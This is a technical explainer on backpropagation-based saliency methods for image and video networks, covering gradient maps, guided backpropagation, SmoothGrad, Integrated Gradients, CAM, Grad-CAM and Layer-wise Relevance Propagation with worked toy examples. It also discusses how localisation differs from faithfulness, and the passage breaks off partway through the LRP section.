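# Backpropagation-based saliency for locating evidence in convolutional and video networks

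## What it means to locate a network's evidence

An image classifier given a photograph of a zebra and an elephant returns a score for each class it was built to recognise, but these scores don't show where in the picture the evidence for "elephant" lay. A saliency map is meant to show this by giving every position in the picture (and, in a video, every frame) a score for how much it mattered to one chosen class. One family of methods computes the map by sending a signal from the chosen output back through the network's layers, often by rules that differ from the ordinary gradient.

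Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, tried this on such a photograph with GoogleNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures. Their plain map for "elephant" included the zebra. We cannot tell from the map alone whether it was faulty or whether the network really did use the zebra's body, perhaps because the legs look much the same on both animals. If the network did use it, the map was accurate and the fault lay in the network.

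### The forward pass

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the layer below by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function σ to the sum. The activation of neuron j is therefore a_j = σ(Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j). In most modern image networks, σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which turns negative sums into zero. Activations are then never negative, although weights can be.

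Each neuron in a convolutional layer connects only to a small patch of the layer below, and the layer applies the same set of weights, called a filter, at every position. This produces a feature map, a grid of activations that records how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each place. Pooling layers shrink the grid, usually by keeping the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. The network in Zeiler and Fergus (2013), *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, applies 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels to a 224 by 224 pixel image in steps of two pixels, which gives 96 maps of 55 by 55 after ReLU and pooling. The maps are 6 by 6 by the end of the convolutional part. Fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer below, then produce one score per class, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

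Three positions are enough to do this by hand. Suppose a picture has the activations a = (2, 2, 1), for zebra stripes, for legs of a kind common to both animals, and for an elephant's trunk. Two hidden neurons, without biases, take these as input, and two outputs take the hidden neurons:

- h1 = ReLU(a1 + a2 − a3) = ReLU(2 + 2 − 1) = 3
- h2 = ReLU(−a1 + a2 + 2a3) = ReLU(−2 + 2 + 2) = 2
- elephant = −h1 + 3h2 = −3 + 6 = 3
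- zebra = 2h1 − h2 = 6 − 2 = 4

The zebra score is one point higher than the elephant score, which softmax would turn into probabilities of about 73% and 27%. Stripes and trunk push each hidden neuron in opposite directions. The legs raise both neurons, and both neurons feed both class scores, so the elephant score depends on the legs whichever animal they belong to.

### The backward pass, and why deep maps are coarse

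During training, backpropagation runs through the same connections in the other direction. It starts from the error at the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer to find how a small change in each weight would change the error. The procedure also works without an error. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) placed a 1 on one output unit and a 0 on all the others. They propagated these starting values, called the top-down signal, back to the input to get the derivative of that one output with respect to every input pixel.

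Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, describe how each type of layer handles the signal as it travels backward through the network. At a ReLU, the signal passes only if the neuron was active. At a max-pooling layer, it goes to the input that had the largest activation. At a convolution, it spreads over the inputs through the transposed filter. Saliency methods mostly keep this layer-by-layer backward pass and replace one or more of the rules.

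Backpropagation can stop at a deep layer instead of continuing to the pixels. The resulting map has few cells, and each corresponds to a unit that covers a large part of the image, called its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives a formula for the field's width. A layer with a filter k pixels wide adds k − 1 times the product of the step sizes of all earlier layers, so every halving of the grid doubles what later layers add. In VGG-16, a widely used 2014 network, a unit in the final feature map has a field 212 pixels wide, and the centres of neighbouring fields are 32 pixels apart. In ResNet-50 the field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the usual 224-pixel input.

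The activation of a final-layer cell in ResNet-50 could therefore come from almost any pixel, which would make it unjustified to draw the cell as a bright square over the elephant. Luo and colleagues' results partly justify doing so. Central pixels reach a unit by many more paths than pixels at the edge of its field. For simplified networks (linear layers, random weights), they prove that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian. The Gaussian's width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full field grows in proportion to the number of layers. A deep unit thus reflects mainly the pixels beneath it, though they also found that this effective field can widen during training.

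The choice of layer involves a trade-off between spatial precision and relevance to the object. When Zhang and colleagues drew maps for "tabby cat" from several layers of VGG-16, the high-layer maps covered larger areas with poor spatial accuracy, while the low-layer maps located small features precisely. However, low-layer neurons respond to edges and colours, so their maps do little to show where the cat is.

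### Two early kinds of video network

The simplest way to classify a video is to run an image network on each frame and pool the results. Hiley, Preece and Hicks (2019) note in *Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks* that this loses the relation between frames.

Donahue, Hendricks and colleagues (2014), in *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description*, passed each frame through a convolutional network and fed the resulting vectors, in order, to a long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network that carries a memory from one frame to the next. At frame t the memory becomes

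c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t

where g_t is new content, computed from the current frame and the LSTM's previous output, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gates f_t and i_t take values between 0 and 1 and set how much old memory to keep and how much new content to admit. Another gate, o_t, controls what leaves the cell: h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t). Unlike a ReLU's output, h_t can be negative.

The network applies the same weights to every frame. To recognise activities, it took clips of 16 frames, predicted a class at each frame and averaged the probabilities into one label. Evidence in the third frame can therefore affect the label directly, through that frame's prediction, and indirectly, through the memory that influences the prediction at every later frame. A backward pass has to trace both effects, through time as well as through the layers.

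C3D, the network that Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014) built in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*, treats a clip as a three-dimensional block and slides filters over it that cover 3 by 3 pixels and 3 frames. It has no memory cell. Tran and colleagues argue that an ordinary two-dimensional filter applied to a stack of frames produces a single flat image, which loses the timing after one layer, while a three-dimensional filter produces another block. They compared filters of different temporal depth on UCF101, a set of videos of 101 human actions. Filters one frame deep, which amount to two-dimensional filters on separate frames, did worst, and filters three frames deep did best.

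In video networks, coarsening affects time as well as space. C3D's first pooling layer leaves the time axis alone and each later one halves it, so 16 input frames are reduced to two time steps by the last convolution. Hiley and colleagues also point out that a high score somewhere in a frame may reflect an object's appearance or its motion, and the map does not separate the two. Transformers and state-space models, which were applied to video later, pass information between positions differently.

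### Where the object is, and what the network used

The elephant map that also covered the zebra does badly when compared with a box that a person has drawn around the elephant. This comparison measures localisation, the agreement between a map and a human annotation. It is the right test if the purpose is to find objects, as it largely was for Zhang and colleagues, but it does not measure faithfulness, which is whether the map agrees with what the network actually used. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced a popular kind of map, defines faithfulness as the ability to accurately explain the function the model learned. It adds that a fully faithful explanation would arguably be a description of the entire model, which nobody could understand at a glance.

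Samek and colleagues use a handwritten 3 to illustrate the gap between localising a digit and explaining its classification. A map that highlights the whole digit localises it perfectly but explains little, because those pixels alone do not rule out an 8 or a 9. The evidence that distinguishes the 3 is the horizontal bar together with the missing stroke on the left, where there is no ink to highlight.

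A saliency map can also be faithful to the network and still score badly on localisation. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, consider a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises cars partly by the road, then a map that marks the road is correct, but a test against the car's bounding box penalises it. A localisation score is evidence about faithfulness only if we assume that the network relies on the object itself, and users often draw the map to check that assumption.

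### Hiding parts of the picture

Perturbation methods test what a network depends on more directly, by systematically hiding parts of the input and measuring how the score changes. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made that probability drop sharply, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball" when the ball was still in view. They took such examples as clear evidence that the model locates objects rather than just using the surroundings. However, they showed only three pictures, which is weak support for a general claim about the model.

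RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, uses random masks instead of a sliding square. Each mask starts as a 7 by 7 grid whose cells are on or off with equal probability. The program enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, so as not to add sharp edges, and shifts it by a random amount. The importance of a pixel λ is then the average score over the masks that leave it visible:

S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

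where I is the image, M the mask and f the network's score for the chosen class. The estimate took 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, each of them a separate forward pass, whereas a backpropagation map needs roughly one pass up and one down. The expense buys generality. RISE needs no access to weights or activations, and there is no backward rule to dispute.

Perturbation can also be used to evaluate maps made by other methods. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe sorting the inputs by the map's scores, disturbing the highest-ranked first, and tracking the prediction. If the prediction score falls steeply, the map has found inputs the network depended on. Petsiuk and colleagues turned this idea into two curves. For the deletion curve, they set pixels to a constant value in batches, starting with the highest-ranked, and plot the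 class probability against the fraction removed. A smaller area under this curve indicates a better map. For the insertion curve, they start from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restore the pixels in the same order, so a larger area indicates a better map.

Insertion uses a blurred canvas to reduce the risk that the restored pixels form a misleading shape. On a plain canvas, an oval patch may lead the classifier to answer "balloon". Blurring does not work for deletion, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

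With ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures, RISE beat Grad-CAM on both deletion (0.108 against 0.123) and insertion (0.727 against 0.677). I would not read too much into the deletion result, because some of RISE's lead may come from building its maps by dimming pixels to zero, which is also how the deletion test removes them.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion because it starts from the real image and tests the network on inputs close to it, while insertion starts from an arbitrary canvas far from it. The paper also finds that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion, so a ranking of methods can depend on which curve is used. In both tests, many of the altered images resemble nothing in the training data, so a score may fall because the input is strange, even if the hidden part was not evidence for the class.

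### How far the two scores agree

The distinction between localisation and faithfulness matters in practice, because measurements from 2026 give little support for assuming that maps that land on objects are generally faithful. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) covered each cell of a 16 by 16 grid with the image's mean value, recorded the change in the class score, and compared the resulting ranking of cells with that of a gradient-weighted map. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.20 for one network and 0.14 for another. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a simple edge map, included only as a control, scored 0.650 in the pointing game, which counts a hit when a map's highest point falls on the named object. It scored higher than every explanation method that returned a map for all 200 frames. Ranking the methods by faithfulness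 gave a different order from every ranking by localisation.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort brain scans into three types of tumour, with and without an extra loss term that encourages Grad-CAM maps to stay consistent when the image is cropped or flipped. With the term, localisation, measured by pointing-game accuracy, rose from 27.24% to 36.02%, but faithfulness did not consistently improve. The deletion area worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, the insertion area improved from 0.73 to 0.78, and a third perturbation measure stayed at 0.57. The changes in the two areas are no larger than the spread between splits of the data, and they compare two different networks, not two maps of one network, so they do not establish that faithfulness fell.

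Their pituitary tumour results are ambiguous in the same way as the elephant example, but the ambiguity matters more here. Both networks classified over 94% of those scans correctly, but the map's peak landed on the tumour in fewer than 13%. Earlier work on the same scans had predicted the tumour type from parts of the image outside the tumour. The maps may be poor, or they may be accurate and show that the networks rely on the wrong part of the scan.

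## Gradient maps and class activation maps, 2013 to 2017

The Grad-CAM maps that missed most of the pituitary tumours belong to a line of methods that began with a simpler quantity, the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from the linear case. If a classifier scores a class as S_c(I) = w_cᵀI + b_c, the size of each weight shows how much the matching pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular image I₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a function of the same form:

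S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

One backward pass yields w. The saliency map is the absolute value of w at each pixel or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value across the three channels. Simonyan and colleagues used the class score before softmax, because a class's softmax probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall.

The small network from the previous section makes this concrete. The top-down signal for "elephant" reaches the two hidden neurons as (−1, 3), the weights that connect them to that output. Both neurons are active, so the signal passes unchanged and spreads over the inputs:

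- stripes: (−1)(1) + (3)(−1) = −4
- legs: (−1)(1) + (3)(1) = 2
- trunk: (−1)(−1) + (3)(2) = 7

The gradient is (−4, 2, 7), so a small increase in trunk raises the elephant score by seven times that increase, and a small increase in stripe lowers it by four times that increase.

Without the signs, the map for "elephant" is (4, 2, 7). The gradient for "zebra" is (3, 1, −4), so its map is (3, 1, 4). The two heatmaps would look much alike, even though the signed gradients point in nearly opposite directions. *Grad-CAM* reports the same weakness in real networks, where pixel-level gradient maps for different classes were nearly identical.

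Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that taking the absolute value of the gradient gave clearer pictures on ImageNet than keeping its sign. Their explanation is that a dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones, so the sign depends on the lighting as well as the class. On handwritten digits, which are always white, a positive gradient indicates support for the class.

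### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Someone looking for the network's evidence usually wants each pixel's contribution, the part of the present score that the pixel accounts for. Samek and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. The gradient is large on the flowers, even though they are not evidence for a rooster, because changing those pixels in the right way would uncover more of the bird and raise the rooster score.

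The same thing happens in the small network when the picture has no trunk and its activations are (2, 3, 0). Both hidden neurons remain active, so the gradient is still (−4, 2, 7), and its highest value is at the trunk.

Multiplying each derivative by its input corrects this. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the product a reasonable starting point because people who debug linear models routinely look at coefficient times feature value. Gradient times input is (−8, 4, 7) for the original picture, which sums to its elephant score of 3, and (−8, 6, 0) for the trunkless picture, which sums to its score of −2. The sums equal the scores because the network has no biases; with biases, they would differ by the b in the Taylor expansion. In ReLU networks, the product also matches the result of the simplest rule of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation.

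Multiplying the gradient by the input gives every zero-valued input a score of zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is coded as 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the network recognises it correctly. For the same reason, the map can't highlight the missing stroke that distinguishes a handwritten 3 from an 8. They add that the product looks sharper partly because the photograph is sharp, since an edge in the photograph can appear in the map even where the gradient has none.

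### Three rules for the ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus designed the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, to show what pattern had excited a single intermediate unit. They set every other activation in the unit's layer to zero and ran the layers in reverse. At a pooling layer, the deconvnet puts each value back where the maximum had been, using positions ("switches") recorded on the forward pass. It then sets negative values to zero, on the reasoning that feature maps are never negative, so their reconstructions should not be either. Finally, it applies the transposed filters. In one case, the image patches that most excited a feature map seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the map was responding to grass in the background.

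Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvnet is mostly ordinary backpropagation. Its transposed filters and pooling switches perform the same operations as the gradient, and only the treatment of the ReLU differs. At a ReLU, backpropagation blocks the signal wherever the neuron was inactive in the forward pass, while the deconvnet blocks it wherever the signal itself is negative, whether or not the neuron was active.

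Guided backpropagation applies both tests. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) needed it in *Striving for Simplicity* because their network had no max-pooling, and so no switches for the deconvnet to use. For the higher layers of that network, the deconvnet produced no recognisable structure, while guided backpropagation produced sharp images. *Striving for Simplicity* states that neither method computes a true gradient. The table applies the three rules to "elephant" in the original picture and in a second picture, (3, 2, 0), which has more stripe and no trunk and leaves the second hidden neuron inactive.

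| Rule at a ReLU | Signal passes if | Map for (2, 2, 1) | Map for (3, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the neuron was active | (−4, 2, 7) | (−1, −1, 1) |
| Deconvnet | the signal is positive | (−3, 3, 6) | (−3, 3, 6) |
| Guided backpropagation | both hold | (−3, 3, 6) | (0, 0, 0) |

For the original picture, guided backpropagation turns the hidden signal (−1, 3) into (0, 3), and multiplying the 3 by the second hidden neuron's weights gives (−3, 3, 6) at the inputs. Some versions also set negative values at the inputs to zero. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) keeps a pixel only if every derivative along some path down to it is positive, which would leave (0, 3, 6).

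The deconvnet gives the same map for both pictures because, without pooling, nothing in its backward pass depends on the picture. This is consistent with the failure that Springenberg and colleagues saw. They also added max-pooling to their network after training, so that the deconvnet had switches, but guided backpropagation still gave better images. Adding pooling to a trained network might handicap the deconvnet, so they repeated the comparison on a network trained with pooling from the start and got the same result.

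Guided backpropagation produces its cleaner picture by discarding evidence against the class. In this example, the first hidden neuron, which lowers the elephant score, has no influence on the map, and multiplying (−3, 3, 6) by the inputs and summing gives 6, twice the actual score. The maps also become less sensitive to the class. With clipping at the inputs, the maps for "elephant" and "zebra" are (0, 3, 6) and (2, 2, 0), so both now mark the legs as support. When Smilkov and colleagues compared several methods on pictures containing two objects, guided backpropagation separated the objects least well, and they could not say why. Randomisation tests from 2018 onwards raised a more serious doubt about whether guided backpropagation's maps depend much on what the network has learned.

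### Noise, and averaging it away

Raw gradient maps of photographs are speckled, with bright pixels scattered over regions that seem unrelated to the class. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the network may really rely on these scattered pixels, but they favour the explanation that the derivative fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. To check, they gradually changed one image by a small amount in a random direction. The final image looked the same as the original to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. Yet the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated widely, even relative to the largest derivative anywhere in the image.

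ReLUs make such swings likely. In the small network, if legs stay at 2 and trunk stays at 1 while stripes increase past 4, the second hidden neuron switches off and the gradient jumps from (−4, 2, 7) to (−1, −1, 1). The elephant score hardly changes at that point, but the legs change from evidence for an elephant to evidence against one. A large network has many ReLUs, and an image can be close to the switching points of many of them.

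SmoothGrad, their remedy, averages the maps of n noisy copies of the image:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + ε), with each ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

At the switching point, half of the noisy copies would fall on each side, and the average would approach (−2.5, 0.5, 4). Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond about 50 copies. The averaging also works with other gradient methods, including guided backpropagation.

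The SmoothGrad paper compares maps by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, it found SmoothGrad maps more coherent than raw gradients, meaning that the highlights stayed on the object. This is a judgement about localisation, so it would favour SmoothGrad even if the network did use scattered pixels. The paper acknowledges that the sharpening may have other causes, such as a different effect of noise on different textures. Display choices also affect how the maps look, because a few pixels have gradients so far above the rest that a map can look almost entirely black unless values above the 99th percentile are capped.

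*AdaptGrad* (2024) found that SmoothGrad introduces noise of its own, because adding Gaussian noise pushes some pixels outside the valid range and the gradients taken there contaminate the average. This contamination reached 12.62% in its experiment. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes SmoothGrad with a safeguard that keeps every noisy copy within the valid range.

### Integrated Gradients

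Averaging gradients over a small neighbourhood does not help if the score is flat throughout that neighbourhood. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the gradient assigns no importance to x, even though x is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

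They therefore compare the input x with a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal, usually a black image. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance covered:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average derivative is ½ and the distance is 2, so x receives an attribution of ½ × 2 = 1. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral to within 5%, and comparing the total attribution with F(x) − F(x′) helps check whether the steps are fine enough.

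For the elephant, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives (−8, 4, 7), the same as gradient times input. Every point on the path is a scaled-down copy of the picture, and without biases the same neurons are active at every scale, so the gradient never changes. The two methods differ when some ReLU switches on or off along the path, which is common in real networks because they have biases.

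Sundararajan and colleagues justify their maps by setting out conditions that any attribution method should meet, rather than by experiment. They argue that every test they could think of confused artefacts of altering the image, a badly behaved network and a badly behaved attribution method. Sensitivity requires that if the input and baseline differ in a single feature and the predictions differ, that feature receives a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both fail this condition. Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Only methods that integrate gradients along some path meet both conditions as well as completeness, linearity and zero attribution for any input the function ignores. The straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

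This uniqueness depends on which methods are considered. If averages over several paths are allowed, the Shapley–Shubik method from economics also meets the conditions, and it can give different attributions. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, while Shapley–Shubik splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the point more generally. Several sets of axioms now single out the straight-line method, which strengthens the case for treating it as the standard member of its family, but each set fixes the kind of attribution and the path in advance.

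The axioms also do not specify which baseline to use. With a black baseline, the factor (x_i − x′_i) is zero for every black pixel, so the black ball again receives no attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that an image of pure noise would represent absence equally well, though black may give cleaner edges. A near-zero score alone does not make an image a suitable baseline. Someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, but attributions computed from that baseline would reflect the microscope as well as the input.

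### Class Activation Mapping

The methods so far run the backward pass all the way to the pixels. Class Activation Mapping (CAM) stops at the last convolutional layer and uses a feature of certain networks that makes the map almost free to compute. In these networks a global average pooling layer reduces each final feature map to a single number, and one layer of weights turns those numbers into class scores. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, write f_k(x, y) for the activation of feature map k at position (x, y), and w_k^c for its weight in the score of class c. They leave out the bias and the constant that turns a sum into an average. The score is then

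S_c = Σ_k w_k^c Σ_{x,y} f_k(x, y) = Σ_{x,y} Σ_k w_k^c f_k(x, y)

Swapping the order of the two sums is the whole derivation. The inner sum on the right,

M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k^c f_k(x, y)

is the class activation map, and its cells add up exactly to the class score. Enlarged to the size of the picture, it becomes a heatmap.

Suppose the two hidden neurons of the small network were feature maps with activations (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) over a strip of three cells, with a zebra on the left and an elephant on the right. With the elephant weights −1 and 3, the map is (−3, 2, 6), which sums to the score of 5. The zebra's cell correctly counts against "elephant".

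Zhou and colleagues also argue that average pooling trains a network to respond to a whole object, because every part that activates a feature map raises the average. With max pooling, only the strongest part affects the score. In their comparison, networks with the two kinds of pooling classified about equally well, but those with average pooling localised better.

Most classifiers of the time did not have this structure. To apply CAM to AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet, Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers and some other late layers, added a new convolutional layer and global average pooling, and trained the modified networks further on 1.3 million ImageNet images. In most cases classification accuracy fell by one or two percentage points. AlexNet's top-1 error rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, so they added two more convolutional layers, which reduced the loss. A larger problem for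 anyone who wants to understand a particular network is that the map explains the rebuilt network, and the original may have used different evidence.

### Grad-CAM and the cost in resolution

*Grad-CAM* obtains the weights from the gradient instead, so the network can stay as it is. Its authors, Selvaraju and colleagues, run the backward pass from the class score y^c only as far as the chosen convolutional layer, and average the gradient over all Z positions of each feature map A^k:

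α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_{i,j} ∂y^c/∂A^k_{ij}

The map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

L^c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c A^k)

In a CAM-type network, as Zhou and colleagues formulate it, the derivative of the score with respect to every cell of feature map k is w_k^c. The average of these derivatives is therefore also w_k^c, so Grad-CAM reproduces CAM apart from the final ReLU. On the three-cell strip, Grad-CAM gives (0, 2, 6). Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because without it the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class and localised worse. Grad-CAM works with any differentiable output, not only a class score, so they could also apply it to networks that caption pictures or answer questions about them.

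Grad-CAM resembles gradient times input computed at a deep layer instead of at the pixels, but it first averages the gradient over positions. Averaging is harmless in a CAM-type network, where the gradient is the same at every position. Fully connected layers can weight positions differently, and averaging then loses information. For example, if a network has a single feature map with activations 2 and 1 in two cells, and a fully connected layer weights them by 3 and −3, the score is 3 and all of the support comes from the first cell. But the gradients average to zero, so the Grad-CAM map is blank.

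A Grad-CAM map is also coarse. For VGG it has 14 by 14 cells, or 196 values for a picture of about 50,000 pixels, and many networks end in a grid of only 7 by 7. Selvaraju and colleagues note that such a map can show where a cat is without showing why the network called it a tiger cat. Their Guided Grad-CAM method enlarges the map and multiplies it by a guided backpropagation map, which brings out the stripes, ears and eyes. The Grad-CAM factor limits the result to the right animal. All the fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, so the doubts about that method apply to it too.

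Another way to gain resolution is to compute the map at an earlier layer, where the grid can have 56 by 56 cells, according to *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026). As with the tabby cat maps, the finer detail has a drawback. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM was significantly worse at separating classes in the shallower layers of a ResNet. Layer-CAM (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adapts the method to such layers by weighting each cell of each feature map by that cell's own gradient, if positive, instead of by the average gradient. In the two-cell example, it returns (6, 0) instead of a blank. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) credits Layer-CAM and a related method with showing that shallow feature maps hold finer information about the class, though with more noise.

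Applied work in 2025 and 2026 relies most visibly on the class activation family of these methods. *VR-FuseNet* (2025) used Layer-CAM to explain a classifier of retinal photographs, and the 2026 brain-scan experiments used Grad-CAM. *DD-CAM* (2026), which looks for the smallest explanation sufficient for a prediction, cites CAM, Grad-CAM and Layer-CAM as earlier work. Integrated Gradients remains the usual reference point for attribution at the level of single inputs. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* still describes the last convolutional layer as the common choice for class activation maps, but its own method uses the map from a deep layer to clean up the map from a shallow one.

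## Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, from 2015

A class activation map adds up exactly to the class score, but it has a coarse grid and requires a network with suitable last layers. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), from the same year, tries to divide the score among the input pixels of an ordinary network. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) set out to write a classifier's output f(x) as a sum with one term per pixel, called the pixel's relevance. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it.

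### Conservation

The backward pass starts with the score itself on the chosen output, where the gradient methods start with a 1. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs, and each input adds up the shares that arrive from the neurons above it. If every neuron passes on exactly the amount it received, the total stays the same at every layer:

f(x) = … = Σ_j R_j = Σ_i R_i = … = Σ_p R_p

Here j and i index the neurons of two neighbouring layers, and p indexes the pixels. Bach and colleagues call this a conservation law and count any method that obeys it as a form of LRP.

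The conservation law rules out very few ways of dividing the score among the pixels. For example, a method could divide it in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. The total would be right, but every pixel would have the same sign as the score, so nothing in the picture could count against the class. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives two even cruder methods that conserve the score, spreading it evenly over all the pixels and giving all of it to the first pixel. Conservation means that relevance is measured in points of score, but whether the map is meaningful depends on the rule for dividing them.

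### The basic rule and the gradient

Write z_ij = a_i w_ij for what input i contributes to neuron j in the forward pass, and z_j for the sum of these contributions and the bias. The basic rule divides relevance in the same proportions:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) R_j

In the small network with the activations (2, 2, 1) for stripes, legs and trunk, the elephant score of 3 is made up of −3 from the first hidden neuron and 6 from the second, so these are their relevances. The first neuron has contributions of 2, 2 and −1, which sum to 3. The second has −2, 2 and 2, which sum to 2. The division is therefore:

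- first hidden neuron: −3 × (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) = (−2, −2, 1)
- second hidden neuron: 6 × (−2/2, 2/2, 2/2) = (−6, 6, 6)
- map: (−8, 4, 7), which sums to 3

In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same map as gradient times input. For the neurons just below the output, relevance R_j equals activation a_j times g_j, the gradient of the score with respect to that activation. If this equality holds at one layer, it also holds at the layer below. An active neuron has a_j = z_j, so R_j / z_j = g_j, and the basic rule becomes R_i = a_i Σ_j w_ij g_j. By the chain rule, the sum is the gradient at input i. Inactive neurons pass on neither relevance nor gradient, so the equality holds all the way down to the pixels. It still holds with biases if z_j includes them, but biases absorb or add relevance, so the pixel relevances no longer sum to the score.

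Bach and colleagues wrote that LRP differs from partial derivatives because it does not need the neurons to be differentiable. This is true of the framework. One of their classifiers used a discontinuous step to distinguish polygons from circles, and the map still showed positive relevance near polygons and weakly negative relevance near circles. The basic rule also differs from the gradient when the activation function is curved. At z = 2, the gradient uses the slope of tanh, about 0.07, while the basic rule in effect uses the ratio tanh(2)/2, about 0.48.

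For a ReLU network, LRP's basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input. It can therefore suffer from gradient shattering, the rapid fluctuation that makes raw gradient maps speckled. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, found this noise when they applied the basic rule throughout VGG-16, and they attributed it to the equality with gradient times input. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that LRP avoids gradient shattering because it does not rely on gradients, but this can only be true of LRP's other rules.

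Samek and colleagues ranked the regions of 5,040 ImageNet pictures by LRP and, separately, by sensitivity, the size of the gradient. They then replaced patches of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, starting with the highest-ranked. GoogleNet's score fell much faster in the LRP order. But gradient times input might also have beaten sensitivity, so this early evidence does not settle whether LRP is better than gradient times input.

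### What the other rules repair

Bach and colleagues were worried about neurons whose incoming contributions nearly cancel, because dividing by a z_j close to zero produces enormous shares. If stripes rise to 3.9 in the small network, the second hidden neuron's sum is −3.9 + 2 + 2 = 0.1, and its relevance is only 0.3. The basic rule splits this relevance into −11.7 for stripes and 6 each for legs and trunk, so a neuron that hardly affects the score contributes some of the largest numbers to the map.

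The ε rule adds a constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as z_j. With ε = 1, the neuron above divides by 1.1 instead of 0.1, so its shares shrink by a factor of 11, while those of a neuron with a sum of 50 shrink by only about 2%. The drawback is that the stabiliser absorbs some of the relevance, and a very large ε absorbs almost all of it.

The αβ rule avoids the cancellation without this leak by dividing relevance separately over positive contributions (z⁺) and negative ones (z⁻):

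R_i = Σ_j (α z⁺_ij / z⁺_j − β z⁻_ij / z⁻_j) R_j, with α − β = 1

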